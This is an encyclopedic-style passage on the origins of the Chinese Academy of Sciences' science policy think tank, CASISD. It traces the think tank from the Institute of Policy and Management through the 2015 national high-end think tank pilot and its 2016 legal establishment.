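# The CAS Institutes of Science and Development: how the Institute of Policy and Management became a national think tank

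## The Institute of Policy and Management and policy research at the academy before 2015

The Institutes of Science and Development (CASISD) is the science and technology policy think tank of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the state body that runs a large share of China's public research. It is one organisation despite the plural in its English name, and its Chinese name is closer to "research institute for science and technology strategy consulting". In *Targets and positioning*, CAS gives it the jobs of supporting the academy's elected scientists in their duty to advise the state and of serving as the platform that brings together the academy's work on strategy and policy. CAS set it up in 2015 and 2016 on the basis of the Institute of Policy and Management (IPM), which had studied science policy since the 1980s.

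### The academy and its elected advisers

Many national academies of science are mainly societies of distinguished members. CAS also elects such members, but *The Chinese Academy of Sciences*, an outside overview by Blanpied from about 2007, describes its large network of research institutes as the core of the system. CAS modeled itself on the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1949, and until the early 1980s its institutes did nearly all the research in China, while most universities only taught. In 2003 the institutes still carried out 28 percent of the country's research and development, compared with 10 percent for higher education. In *中国科学院70年*, a speech for the academy's seventieth anniversary, CAS president Bai Chunli (2019) said it had grown from 17 institutes and about a thousand researchers to more than 100 institutes and nearly 70,000 people.

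According to its Academic Divisions (CASAD), CAS has three parts: a network of research institutes, a system of higher education, and a society of elected members, which is CASAD itself. The higher education system includes the University of Science and Technology of China, which CAS established in 1958, and a graduate school whose administration it centralised in 2001. Preparations for the Academic Divisions began in January 1954. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved a first list of 233 members in May 1955, and the inauguration followed in June. One of the original divisions covered philosophy and the social sciences, but none of today's six covers the social sciences. The six are mathematics and physics, chemistry, life sciences and medicine, earth sciences, information technology, and other technological sciences. They have more than 800 Chinese members and 146 foreign ones.

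According to CASAD's *History*, the Academic Divisions are the state's highest advisory body in science and technology. Their members advise on scientific questions that affect the economy and society, on national plans for science, on the development of particular disciplines and on major government decisions about research. They also elect new members, review research programmes and institutions, and organise academic exchanges.

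CASAD also claims to have served as a national think tank continuously since 1955, which is hard to accept without qualification. At the inauguration, China's leaders welcomed "a national academic leadership center for science", which suggests directing research more than advising a government. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the academy barely functioned as before, and by Blanpied's figures its 1967 budget was 16 percent of its 1965 budget. The academy's duty to advise dates from the 1950s, but it probably began advising steadily much later.

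A body of this kind also has limits. Each division studies and advises on topics within its own field, and the state grants membership for life as an honour for scientific achievement. A division of chemists can judge well where chemistry is going. But since the social sciences dropped out, no division has specialised in questions of economics and administration, such as whether the government should pay for a chemistry institute by annual grant or by contract, and how to tell which works better.

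### Why policy research became a specialism in the 1980s

Such questions became urgent in the mid-1980s. Under the planned economy, the state assigned and paid for research, and most institutes were separate from the enterprises that might have used their results. In March 1985, a year after the decision to reform industry, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a decision on reforming the science and technology system, which required scientific work to serve the economy. A review by a national policy research centre, *中国科技体制改革的回顾与展望* (1992), lists the changes that followed: a market for technology, a new system of appropriations, contracts, competitive science funds, and directors responsible for their own institutes. By the end of 1988, China's research institutes were earning 3.83 billion yuan from work for the economy and society, which for the first time exceeded the operating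 funds they received from all levels of government.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2018), in *科研院所改革政策主体演化研究*, collected 293 central government documents on the reform of research institutes from 1984 to 2015 and mapped which agencies had issued them together. The science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax administration were at the centre of this network. They found that up to 2002 the reform aimed to change what kind of organisation a research institute was, but slower reform of government administration held it back. Each document relied on assumptions about how institutes respond to money and rules, and in 1985 few people in China studied this professionally.

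According to the 1992 review, officials had agreed that research money should go to three levels of work, from long-term science to the improvement of existing industry, but they had no sound method for deciding the shares. In practice, the review says, the money tended to go to whoever called for it most loudly. What China calls "soft science", meaning research on policy, planning and management, developed partly in response. The review counts nearly 1,000 soft-science bodies with almost 30,000 researchers and more than 6,000 completed studies by the early 1990s. These figures come from a centre that works in the same field, and they measure activity, not influence on policy. The review also says the studies had become an important reference for decision-makers, but it doesn't name a decision that any of them changed.

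The central government was also building institutes of this type. The Institute for International Technology and Economy, which studies technological innovation and economic development for the Development Research Centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, dates from November 1985 (*Institute for International Technology and Economy*, 2026).

### The Institute of Policy and Management

CAS founded IPM in the same year, according to the academy's *New leader of Institute of Policy and Management named* (2003), a short notice on a change of director. The notice does not give the month, name the founding director or describe the research groups that went into the institute, and the public record of IPM's first fifteen years is thin. The notice also does not link the founding to the March decision, though the timing is consistent with a direct response.

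According to the notice, IPM's researchers combined the social and natural sciences and did theoretical, methodological and applied work on national strategies, policies and management for developing science and technology. They also advised government departments, local authorities and IPM's own parent body, CAS, on subjects from economic growth to the running of enterprises. A later profile, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Mu Rongping*, describes a wider field that includes development strategy, reform policy and public administration.

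The two well-documented directors, Fang Xin and Mu Rongping, both moved into policy from science or engineering, a natural route because the field had hardly existed when they were students. Fang trained in mechanical and then optical engineering, was a visiting scholar in management science at George Washington University in 1987 and 1988, and received a doctorate in economics and management from Tsinghua University in 1997. According to her Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) biography, she rose from section chief for policy research to vice director and then director of IPM. She left in late April 2003 for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Mu, a physicist with a doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin, had joined IPM in 1990 and become vice director in 2000. CAS put him in charge as executive vice director on 20 May 2003 and made him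 full director on a later 23 October, according to Oxford TMCD's *Rongping Mu (Chinese Academy of Science)*.

Mu held several other posts at the same time, which show how much IPM's reach depended on its director. He ran the academy's Evaluation Research Center and edited *Science Research Management*, an academic journal published every two months. At another point he headed CAS centres for innovation and development and for intellectual property. He was also a vice president of the national association for science policy research and chaired its sub-commission on science and technology policy.

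That association, CASISD and a centre at Tsinghua University jointly sponsor a second journal, *Studies in Science of Science*, in which Wang and colleagues published their count of reform documents. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Journals & Societies* lists eight titles for its School of Public Policy and Management, which IPM hosted. They include *Science Research Management*, *Studies in Science of Science* and the academy's *Bulletin*, but the list does not separate the journals IPM edited from those that partners edited.

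IPM hosted the school jointly with other parts of the university and some teams from the academy's geography institute, under a policy of merging university schools with research institutes. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Introduction* (2016) counts 29 professors, 31 associate professors and 8 lecturers at the school. IPM's own staff would have been a different and possibly smaller group.

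The institute's largest project on record is a technology foresight study that Mu led for CAS. Technology foresight is a systematic attempt, usually with panels or surveys of experts, to judge which technologies will matter over a long period, in this case the next 20 years in China. Oxford TMCD's profile lists the study as a key project of the academy but gives no findings. Wan Jinbo, who joined IPM in 2008, led a smaller study in 2009 and 2010 on strategic foresight and its use in planning the development of science and technology. His CASISD curriculum vitae says the academy's own programme for planning and strategy research funded it.

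Other work was more academic or more local. IPM researcher Li Zhenzhen and three colleagues from the University of Aveiro in Portugal wrote about how China's research institutes had changed under the reform that began in 1985 (Huang, Amorim and colleagues, 2005, *The Transition of Chinese S&T Institutes Since 1980s*). In May 2008, less than three months before the Beijing Olympics, IPM co-hosted a forum on urban safety, where Mu gave a keynote on how to run a city (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2008, *CAS institute co-hosts a forum on urban safety in Beijing*). The school's list of publications for 2015 includes one report on high technology and another on the governance of sustainable development (University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, *publications*). This output is respectable but rather scattered, and any influence on decisions is difficult to trace.

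The clearest case of a CAS strategy study that did lead to action is from 1997. Lee recounts in *중국과학원의 혁신*, a Korean study of the academy's reforms, that in the second half of that year CAS sent the central government a report on building a national innovation system for a knowledge-based economy and proposed a programme to carry it out. Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary, endorsed the idea on 4 February 1998, and a leading group under Premier Zhu Rongji approved the Knowledge Innovation Program in principle on 9 June. Under the programme, by Blanpied's account, CAS regrouped 123 institutes into 83, each with its own legal identity. Lee attributes the report to the academy as a whole, so it cannot be credited to IPM, though policy researchers at CAS very likely had some part in it. The report also had an advantage that few policy papers have, because the academy was proposing a programme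 that it would itself receive.

### Who studied, who advised and who planned

CAS and its parts use the term "think tank" freely, for bodies with different roles. IPM was a research institute whose staff studied policy full time, published, taught graduate students and took commissions, but had no power to put their conclusions into effect. The Academic Divisions are a council of working scientists whose advice carries weight because of who they are. When a question lies outside their own science, they need others to do much of the research.

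Headquarters is responsible for planning for the academy itself. Its Bureau of Development and Planning has separate divisions for planning and evaluation, major projects, key laboratories, and strategy research and reform. The bureau's notices in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *规划与评估* cover matters such as drafting the academy's next five-year plan and the annual evaluation of institutes. An IPM researcher could write a paper on how to evaluate institutes, while the bureau could issue the rules and expect the institutes to comply.

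In practice, people and money moved across these boundaries. Wan's foresight project at IPM studied a question that planners had, and the academy's planning money funded it. The bureau had its own division for strategy research, at least in name. The Chinese Academy of Sciences organisation chart also shows a separate bureau to serve the Academic Divisions, along with committees for strategic studies and for development strategy. Pan Jiaofeng, later president of CASISD, had directed both the Bureau of Planning and Strategy and the Bureau of Development and Planning, according to Oxford TMCD's *Jiaofeng Pan (Chinese Academy of Sciences)*.

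IPM was also far from alone on the research side. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Collaborations* describes several neighbours:

- The Center for Forecasting Science opened in February 2006 with four departments, which forecast farm products, strategic resources, the national economy and international markets.
- The National Science Library took shape a month later, when CAS merged four documentation and information centres. It has since done more than 100 projects for the state, provinces, ministries and CAS.
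- The Center for Chinese Agricultural Policy joined the academy's geography institute in October 2000. It works on farm policy, rural poverty, the environment and the balance between city and country.

The library belongs in this group because Chinese research libraries do what they call intelligence work. Their analysts follow publications, patents and foreign science policy and report to decision-makers. The library now has a department for this work, and others for research metrics and intellectual property. The practice is older than the merger. Three years earlier, Ye and Huang (2003) were already writing in *中国科学院战略情报研究工作的发展模式研究* about how CAS should develop its strategic intelligence research.

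Like IPM, all of these units were research bodies. The forecasters supplied projections and the library supplied information about the state of science, but only IPM had science policy as its main subject. None of them had the formal advisory standing of the Academic Divisions, whose members did not include a comparable group of full-time analysts.

In 2000 CAS president Lu Yongxiang called for a "national science think tank" in his report to the members' general assembly. In July 2013 Xi Jinping told the academy to be the first to build a high-level national think tank in science and technology. CAS quoted this instruction in its reform plan, *中国科学院“率先行动”计划暨全面深化改革纲要* (2014).

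Accounts from inside the academy differ on how well its strategy research bodies already worked together. Li Meng (2026), in *中国科学院开展科技战略研究的组织机构演进*, a history from the academy's own institute for the history of science, used archives, policy documents and published reports to reconstruct the bodies that CAS had created for this research. Li finds distinct phases, with new bodies created as national needs changed and aims widening from a single goal to many, and concludes that CAS carried out the research throughout "as an integrated organization". CASISD, however, says that the academy's leaders wanted a new institute in 2016 to integrate "scattered resources".

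Neither source is disinterested, since a CAS programme for strategy research paid for Li's study, and CASISD, as a new institute, has good reason to describe what came before it as disorder. The two descriptions might be compatible if Li means that the institutes, the members and headquarters all served one academy. But CASISD's description of how the work was organised fits the facts better. By 2006 the academy's policy researchers, economic forecasters, farm economists and intelligence analysts worked in separate units, each with its own projects and government clients.

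## The national high-end think tank pilot and who was selected

By the end of 2015, CAS had two assignments to build a think tank. Xi Jinping gave the first in July 2013, to CAS alone and only for science and technology. The second came with the national high-end think tank pilot, a central programme that started in December 2015 with 25 institutions working on subjects from law to defence. CASISD resulted from both assignments, though English accounts often treat them as a single assignment.

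Translation partly explains why a reader could easily mistake Xi's instruction to CAS for the start of the national programme. Xi asked for a "high-level" (高水平) think tank, while the pilot is for "high-end" (高端) ones, but CASISD's English history uses "high-end" for both.

### The 2013 instruction and the Pioneering Initiative

Xi visited CAS on 17 July 2013 and set it four goals, one of which was to build the think tank. He also wanted CAS to be the first in China to make a leap in science and technology, to build a national concentration of innovative talent, and to create world-class research institutions. The academy's leaders turned these goals into a reform plan, the Pioneering Initiative, which a national leading group on science reform approved on 7 July 2014. *以“四个率先”引领科技创新跨越发展* (Bai, 2016) reports that Xi endorsed the plan in a written comment a month later and that CAS launched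 it at an academy-wide video conference on 18 August. CAS aimed to reach the goals largely by about 2020 and fully by about 2030.

In the Pioneering Initiative, CAS wrote that its existing think tank work had no shared research platform, was weakly coordinated, was slow to notice what decision-makers needed, and produced too few good ideas. This supports CASISD's later complaint about "scattered resources", and it is stronger evidence because CAS wrote it before CASISD existed. However, CAS was proposing reforms, so it had a reason to emphasize problems.

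To address this, CAS planned a new institute with the same Chinese name as today's CASISD. The Academic Divisions would take the leading role, and a president would run the institute under a council of government officials, elected members and outside experts. Its researchers would study science's contribution to the country's development and the policies that could support science. They would produce consultation reports, monthly bulletins, confidential briefings and databases. The plan therefore predates the first selections for the national pilot by 16 months.

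### From the January 2015 opinions to the launch

The national programme began with a general policy on 20 January 2015, when the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council published opinions on building "new-type think tanks with Chinese characteristics". *新亮点 新态势 新思考* (2016), the annual review of think tanks by the newspaper Guangming Daily, called this the first programmatic document on think tanks in the history of the People's Republic.

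In *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics* (2015), translated by DigiChina, the two offices complained that China had too few high-quality think tanks and no settled procedure for involving them in decisions. They defined a new-type think tank as a non-profit body that studies strategy and public policy to serve decisions by the party and the government. It had to meet eight standards, including a stable organisation, full-time researchers, secure funding and a charter. The offices wanted to develop 50 to 100 specialised high-end think tanks.

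They also named seven organisations that should take part in trials first: the Central Party School, CAS, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the Development Research Centre, the Chinese Academy of Governance and the China Association for Science and Technology. All except the last joined the pilot that December. CAS's selection was probably nearly settled ten months earlier, and its standing in the state likely mattered more than any comparison of research.

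On 9 November 2015, the party's Central Leading Group for Comprehensively Deepening Reform adopted a plan for the pilot. *A practical guide to China's 29 "national high-end think tanks"* (2021), from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported an unsuccessful online search for the full text. According to Guangming Daily, the plan gave preference to institutions that already had a good foundation and a distinct specialism. Li Wei (2015), then head of the Development Research Centre, said that the plan covered policy research, the use of results, assessment and funding, and that it came with separate rules on managing the think tanks and on their special funds.

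The launch meeting took place in Beijing on 1 December. Two days later, The Beijing News published a list of the 25 institutions, citing unnamed informed sources. Pekingnology reprints the list, which matches the totals Guangming Daily gave for each category.

| Category | Number | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive research bodies directly under the Party centre, the State Council or the Central Military Commission | 10 | Development Research Centre, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, CAS, Chinese Academy of Engineering, Central Party School, Chinese Academy of Governance, Central Compilation and Translation Bureau, Xinhua News Agency, Academy of Military Sciences, National Defence University |
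| Specialised think tanks based at universities and research institutions | 12 | Include Peking University's National School of Development, Wuhan University's Institute of International Law and two units of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences |
| Think tanks based at large state-owned enterprises | 1 | The economics and technology institute of China National Petroleum Corporation |
| "Social" think tanks, outside the state's own institutions | 2 | China Center for International Economic Exchanges, China Development Institute (Shenzhen) |

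The 25 institutions covered more than 20 fields, including national security, finance, law and party building. CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering were the only two on the list for science and technology in general. The total fell to 24 in 2018, when the Central Party School absorbed the Chinese Academy of Governance, and rose to 29 in March 2020, when five more institutions joined.

### Money, access and duties

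The party's Central Propaganda Department leads the pilot, and the national planning office for philosophy and social sciences runs it day to day. A council of national high-end think tanks deliberates on the programme and assesses its members. Wu (2021) describes this arrangement in *从国家高端智库建设谈高端科普智库建设*. Wu was vice president of the Academy of Macroeconomic Research, another of the 25 members, so he knew the rules from working under them.

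Each member receives dedicated money from the central budget through the National Social Science Fund, an unusual source for CAS, whose elected divisions no longer cover the social sciences. Wu doesn't say how much anyone received, but the rules he describes give the institutions a good deal of freedom. They may spend the money on hiring and bonuses, no type of spending has a percentage cap, and a "negative list" names what they may not buy. The finance rules date from 2015. The Capital University of Economics and Business (2018) cited them in *首都高端智库经费管理办法* as a basis for its own rules under a similar scheme run by the city of Beijing.

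Membership also gives a think tank a route to the top leaders of the party and the state, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report from MERICS, a German institute that researches China. Leaders respond by writing comments, called *pishi*, on the reports they receive, in which they can approve an idea, ask for changes or order new research. Comments from senior leaders have become a measure of success, so institutions compete for them.

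The largest members may already have had much of this access. Li Wei's centre took on 69 research projects from the central authorities between 2011 and 2014, and sent them an average of more than 500 reports a year from 2011 to 2015. The State Council also commissioned CAS and several other organisations to evaluate how well officials were carrying out major policies, such as cutting red tape and supporting small businesses. They did this work from June to August 2015, months before the pilot's launch, and Premier Li Keqiang heard third-party evaluations at two State Council meetings that August and September. For CAS, the pilot mostly formalised and funded an existing relationship, while a university institute probably gained more.

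In return, members take on duties well beyond research. The January opinions list five functions: policy advice, theoretical innovation, guidance of public opinion, social service and public diplomacy. Think tanks are supposed to explain party theory, interpret policy and steer public feeling on sensitive topics. By Li Wei's count, his centre placed more than 560 articles interpreting government policy in mainstream media in the first ten months of 2015. The opinions also require think tanks to get permission before publishing research that the party or government has commissioned.

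### Was it CAS or CASISD?

CAS has described the selection in two ways. *Scientists Propose Double Helix Structure Theory for Think Tank Research* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2020), a news item from November 2020, lists CASISD among the first 25 institutions. At a State Council press conference two months earlier, the head of the academy's planning bureau said that CAS was selected for the pilot in November 2015 and then built CASISD as an institute with legal-person status to carry out the pilot's tasks. Lu (2020) reported his remarks for Science and Technology Daily in *中科院连续8年居自然指数全球首位*.

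The planning chief's version is almost certainly right. CASISD's own history also names CAS as the selected body and describes the new institute as the academy's priority under the pilot. The Beijing News list includes CAS but not CASISD. At the launch, Guangming Daily's long report *中国智库建设跨入了新时代* (2015) introduced CAS by describing its Academic Divisions and their advice on matters such as satellites and the creation of a science fund.

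The list includes the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as a whole, among the bodies directly under the centre, and two of its units, one for finance and one for global strategy, among the specialised think tanks. The organisers could therefore have selected a unit of CAS by name, and the fact that they didn't is further evidence that they selected CAS itself. The November 2020 item is best read as shorthand from a press office that was writing about CASISD's research and had no reason to be precise about the 2015 selection.

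CASISD was not yet a legal person when the pilot began, although Guangming Daily reported that CAS had assembled the institute in June 2015. A body without legal personality generally cannot hold its own budget, sign contracts or take responsibility for a programme in its own name, so CASISD would have been an odd choice for a scheme whose standards included secure funding and a charter. It also had almost no record under its new name, so its membership cannot have been a reward for earlier work.

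CAS is the pilot's member, and its standing rests on its elected scientists and its research institutes. CASISD does much of the work on its behalf, and the organisers assessed CASISD on that basis in 2019. In *加强智库建设 推进国家治理体系和治理能力现代化*, a 2017 interview with the academy's *Bulletin*, CASISD's first president, Pan Jiaofeng, called it an important "outlet" through which CAS plays its part as a national high-end think tank.

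### How independent can such a think tank be?

In the same interview, Pan made the fullest case for the programme by anyone at CASISD. He accepted that Chinese leaders already had plenty of advice. Party committees and governments at every level have policy research offices, ministries consult experts, and a national political conference brings in people from outside the party. But he argued that the policy research offices work directly for decision-makers and spend most of their time on immediate problems. Leaders also needed research from specialists with more distance, and people to think about problems that were not yet urgent.

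In Pan's view, government research offices deal mainly with current business, while a think tank should also prepare for future problems. In what he called "reserve" research, a think tank collects data and builds policy models for years before anyone asks, so that it can offer options quickly when a problem arises. He also criticised his own side, saying that many of the reports sent to officials had been too academic to be of much use.

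Others in the pilot agreed that there was too little long-range work. Zeng Lingliang, who headed the Wuhan law institute, told Guangming Daily in 2015 that policy advice too often responded to emergencies, with little forward-looking research or long-term planning. Zeng and Pan both led institutions that stood to gain from the programme, but Zeng is more credible because he was describing a weakness in the existing way of working that he wanted to fix.

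Pan's argument about distance is harder to accept, because several of the pilot's leading members fail his own test. The Development Research Centre belongs to the State Council, and Li Wei said the job of the high-end think tanks was to directly serve the central leadership's decisions. Only two of the 25 were social think tanks, and Pekingnology notes that one of them, the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, is widely regarded as a government body too.

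Most outside scholarship is sceptical that Chinese think tanks are independent. *A hundred think tanks bloom in China*, a European Council on Foreign Relations collection that draws on Chinese-language writing, attributes their lack of independence to reliance on an authoritarian state. Grünberg and Stec conclude that there is now negligible room for truly independent think tanks. The best evidence for this view comes from the government's own rules and actions. The January 2015 opinions set out the principle of "Party management of think tanks", and in 2019 the authorities forced the closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-known private institute that had argued for market reform since 1993.

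Grünberg and Stec do not, however, treat all state think tanks as mouthpieces. They class CAS and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as "semi-official", and think that the two academies' size and academic character give their researchers a wider remit than most other organisations allow. They also accept that official think tanks may debate frankly in private. The January opinions leave some room for this, since they encourage argument between different policy proposals and promise research "without forbidden zones", though with discipline in what reaches the public. The ban on publishing commissioned work makes any such frankness very hard to check.

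Private status would not obviously solve the problem, since an institute inside the state gives up some freedom but gains information and readers. The essay *China's 'New-Type' Private Think Tanks* finds that the continuing influence of state-run think tanks is a major constraint on private ones. In Grünberg and Stec's classification, non-official think tanks have the least direct effect on policy and often struggle to get data.

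Hayward (2018), in *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks and the Internationalization of the State*, treats the new think tanks as places where political groups contest the influence of Chinese and foreign capital on the state. On this view, distance from government is only part of independence, because an institute that doesn't depend on the state may depend on business instead.

Some official commentary rejects independence as an aim. Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, argued that no country has fully independent think tanks, pointing to government funding in Canada and Japan and partisan loyalties in the United States. It concluded that China's should follow the party and stop "touting so-called 'independence.'" Pan, by contrast, wanted think tanks to keep a "third-party" position when reaching conclusions, but also to work closely with government departments, because otherwise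 they could not learn what officials need or get data.

The strongest evidence that CAS can assess policy independently is its work on poverty. From 2016 to 2020, it evaluated the results of the national campaign against poverty, with surveys in 22 provinces, more than 530 counties and over 4,000 villages. Local officials had reason to exaggerate their success, and an outside team that visited villages could catch them. CAS was usefully independent of local government in this work, but it was acting for the central government, which had ordered the evaluation. That kind of independence would not help CAS tell the central government that the campaign itself was a mistake.

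Science policy is a harder test because CAS has a stake in the answer. Its scientists can probably speak quite freely about whether a technology is likely to work, since the party rarely has a fixed position on that. But CAS is advising on its own budget when it addresses how much the state should spend on research and whether the money should go to large public institutes.

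## How the new institute was created in 2015 and 2016

CAS created CASISD in stages between May 2015 and October 2016. It started as a unit inside IPM, and by the end it had taken over IPM's legal identity, so IPM no longer existed under its own name.

| Date | Step | Status of CASISD afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | CAS set up CASISD inside IPM | Unincorporated unit |
| December 2015 or January 2016 | The academy's leaders decided to build a legal-person institute on the basis of IPM | Institute "in preparation" |
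| June 2016 | The institute's first council formed | Still in preparation, but with a governing body |
| October 2016 | The central office that controls public-sector posts gave its approval | Legal-person institute |

### From a unit inside IPM to an institute

According to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the CASISD began in May 2015 as "an unincorporated organization affiliated to" IPM, with the job of coordinating resources and finding an efficient way to sustain strategic studies. CAS had promised much more in the Pioneering Initiative a year earlier, including a president and a council. It was probably running a trial, since it could bring people together under the new name without closing or reorganising anything.

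In June 2015, around the sixtieth anniversary of the Academic Divisions, China Daily (2015) reported that the Divisions were also working to integrate their resources and gain more influence over public policy. Guangming Daily's June date for the institute's assembly probably refers loosely to the May step.

CASISD already existed when the central leadership adopted its plan for the national pilot that November, so the pilot can't explain why CAS wanted such an institute. It does explain why CAS upgraded the institute so soon. In the introduction to its 2017 interview with Pan Jiaofeng, the academy's *Bulletin* linked the legal-person institute directly to the selection of CAS for the pilot, and the timing is consistent with that link.

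CASISD's accounts of when the upgrade was decided differ by a month. Its entry in the academy's yearbook, *中国科学院年鉴* (2019), dates the decision to December 2015 and attributes it to the party group, the Communist Party committee that leads CAS. According to CASISD's English history, "the CAS leadership" made the decision in January 2016. The yearbook is probably more reliable, because it is closer to the events and names the body that decided. January may be when CAS announced the decision or began to act on it.

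For most of 2016 the institute's Chinese name carried the character 筹, which marks a body still in preparation. CAS could apparently create a unit inside one of its institutes on its own, but it needed outside approval to change the institute itself. That approval came in October from the State Commission Office of Public Sectors Reform, which controls the creation of public institutions and how many posts they have. This was a normal step for CAS institutes. The same office had approved the founding of the Institute of Information Engineering in 2011 and a new name for the National Space Science Centre in 2015.

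### What legal personality changed

Most Chinese state research institutes are public institutions, a category that also includes schools and hospitals. An unincorporated unit has to act through its host institution. So while CASISD was a unit of IPM, IPM formally employed its staff, held its money, signed its contracts and was responsible for its work, even if a report carried CASISD's name.

The national finance rules for scientific public institutions require each institution to draw up an annual budget and put its head in charge of its finances. The state owns the institution's equipment and other assets, but under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' asset rules the institution holds and uses them, and named people are responsible for them.

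Legal status also determines who can receive grants. Under its 2014 rules, the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds research across China, registers only bodies with independent legal personality as project hosts. The host must check that applications are truthful, give researchers the time and facilities they need, and supervise the spending. University of Chinese Academy of Sciences rules from 2013 allow only CAS institutes with legal-person status to apply for new graduate programmes.

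Laboratories that CAS institutes run jointly with foreign partners are a different kind of unit, but they show most clearly how contracts work. Under the academy's 2021 rules on joint units, the legal persons on each side sign the agreement, and the host institute has to raise the money to keep the unit running. Similarly, according to the China Association for Science and Technology, a learned society's branch may not adopt its own charter, and the parent society bears legal responsibility for it. CASISD was not a branch of a learned society, but if the same rule applied, it could not have had its own charter at this stage.

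Unincorporated units are not unusual at CAS. The Institute of High Energy Physics lists one among its parts in the yearbook, and by August 2017 the academy's planning bureau had published a notice of trial rules for managing them. They suit cooperation that may not last, but they were a poor fit for what CAS now wanted, a permanent institute that could take on national assignments.

### What came from IPM and what came from elsewhere

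Because the new institute used IPM as its legal base, IPM could go on employing staff, hosting grants and teaching students while the application was pending. A completely new body would have had to wait for legal status before doing any of this. Using IPM may not have been faster, however. CASISD took about as long as the Beijing comprehensive research centre, a new body that went from preparation to approval in less than ten months. Another new body, a centre for space applications, took longer. CAS's party group decided to create it in November 2010, and it did not get legal personality until August 2012.

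CAS has not published how many IPM employees moved to CASISD. Most probably stayed on, since an institution that changes its name normally keeps its staff, contracts and property. Wan Jinbo, for example, was a researcher at IPM and continued at CASISD. At the end of 2018 CASISD had 211 employees, including 178 scientific staff, but without a 2015 figure for IPM it is hard to say how much the staff had grown.

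IPM's graduate programme is easier to trace. By the end of 2018, CASISD had 53 master's students, 102 doctoral students and 63 postdoctoral researchers, with management science and engineering as its main field. A new institute would have struggled to build a programme of this size from nothing in two years. CASISD also continued to recruit under its own name, and issued an admission notice for doctoral students entering in 2025.

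CASISD also took over much of IPM's role in the profession. According to the yearbook, CASISD's journals include *Studies in Science of Science*, a journal of management science, and *Science Research Management*, which IPM's former director Mu Rongping had edited. The yearbook also lists CASISD as the manager of the national association for science policy research. A links page at the Beijing Institute of Technology gives the same web address for that association and IPM, which suggests IPM previously ran the association. In March 2017, Pan's e-mail address was still on IPM's domain.

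The origin of the report series is less certain. A page of special reports on CASISD's website lists 15 items dated from September 2015 to June 2016, all before the October approval. Some are about how other countries manage research programmes and national laboratories, a natural subject for IPM. Others map the structure of science, survey active research fronts or compare countries' strength in basic research, and these look more like the work of the National Science Library's intelligence analysts. The page doesn't name the teams responsible, and the dates may only be when the reports were posted. For example, *2014研究前沿*, on the research fronts of 2014, is dated October 2015.

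The library is the most likely outside contributor. CASISD has an institute for strategic intelligence, which is the library's specialty and was not a known strength of IPM. Pan was also secretary-general of the library's executive board in 2010. This evidence is circumstantial. CASISD says it drew on "relevant CAS institutions" but names only IPM.

### Renaming, merger or new foundation?

Legally, the change was a renaming. According to the yearbook, CAS formed the legal-person institute by renaming IPM, and the central office approved an application for a change of name in October 2016. CASISD's English history instead says that the office approved its "establishment and staffing", which suggests a new organisation. The Chinese wording is more specific and explains why so much of IPM carried over.

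Researchers or teams very likely joined CASISD from other parts of CAS, but there is no good evidence that a second institute merged into it. When CAS merges whole institutes, it usually names them. The yearbook lists the four institutes that formed the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science in 1998, all of which still exist inside it, and the main components of a physics and chemistry institute formed in 1999. For CASISD it lists only IPM. The case for a merger rests mainly on how CAS leaders and CASISD described the change. Bai Chunli, then president of CAS, wrote in his 2016 review that the academy had "integrated forces" to form the institute, and CASISD's history also describes a pooling of researchers.

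CASISD was not new in the usual sense, because it started with IPM's legal identity, journals and students. "Renaming" is the most accurate single word for its creation, although it leaves out the additional researchers and the much larger job. Pan preferred to describe the institute as a new foundation, and said in the 2017 interview that CAS had specially established a legal entity to strengthen its role as a think tank. The institute did have a new purpose, a new council and a president from outside IPM, and CAS had planned it by name in 2014.

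This history explains why sources give three founding years:

- **1985** is the year CAS founded IPM. SCImago, which publishes rankings of research institutions, gives this year next to a mission statement about using the combined strength of CAS to build a science and technology think tank. The statement closely fits CASISD.
- **2015** is when the unincorporated unit began. Bai counted the formation of the institute among the academy's achievements of 2011 to 2015.
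- **2016** is when the legal-person institute received its approval, and also when CASISD's English history places the decision to create it.

CAS institutes date their founding in different ways. The Institute for the History of Natural Sciences traces its origin to a research office of 1957, although it became a full institute only in 1975. It has published an anniversary volume on sixty years of research. The Institute of High Energy Physics gives 1973 as its founding year and treats an institute of 1950 as a predecessor. CASISD dates from 1985 under the first approach and from 2015 or 2016 under the second. For CASISD under its present name, 2015 is the better founding date because the organisation already existed that year, while 2016 is correct only for its legal status.

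### The first president

CAS chose an administrator, Pan Jiaofeng, to run the new institute. He was in office by March 2017, when the *Bulletin* introduced him as CASISD's first president. Pan was born in Shandong province in 1967, earned a master's degree in computer science and engineering from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and then worked for years in education and administration, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *PAN Jiaofeng* (2010). By 2010 he was a vice secretary-general of CAS, head of its Bureau of Planning and Strategy, and deputy director of a CAS centre for innovation and development.

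Pan later directed the Bureau of Development and Planning. He had also run the office of the party group, which decided to turn IPM into CASISD.

In his policy work, he organised a series of studies on China's science and technology up to 2050 and was a main author of its general report. He also organised an evaluation of the Knowledge Innovation Program, the academy's large reform of 1998, and some of the outside evaluations that the State Council commissioned. According to the *Bulletin*'s biography, he also took part in preparing and carrying out the Pioneering Initiative, the plan that called for the institute he later led.

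This made him a strong choice for an institute that needed cooperation from the rest of CAS. He knew the planners and had dealt with the institutes, and he could probably get a hearing from the academy's leaders more easily than a career researcher at IPM could. But because its president had helped design the academy's reforms, CASISD was a less convincing judge of them.

### The Chinese and English names

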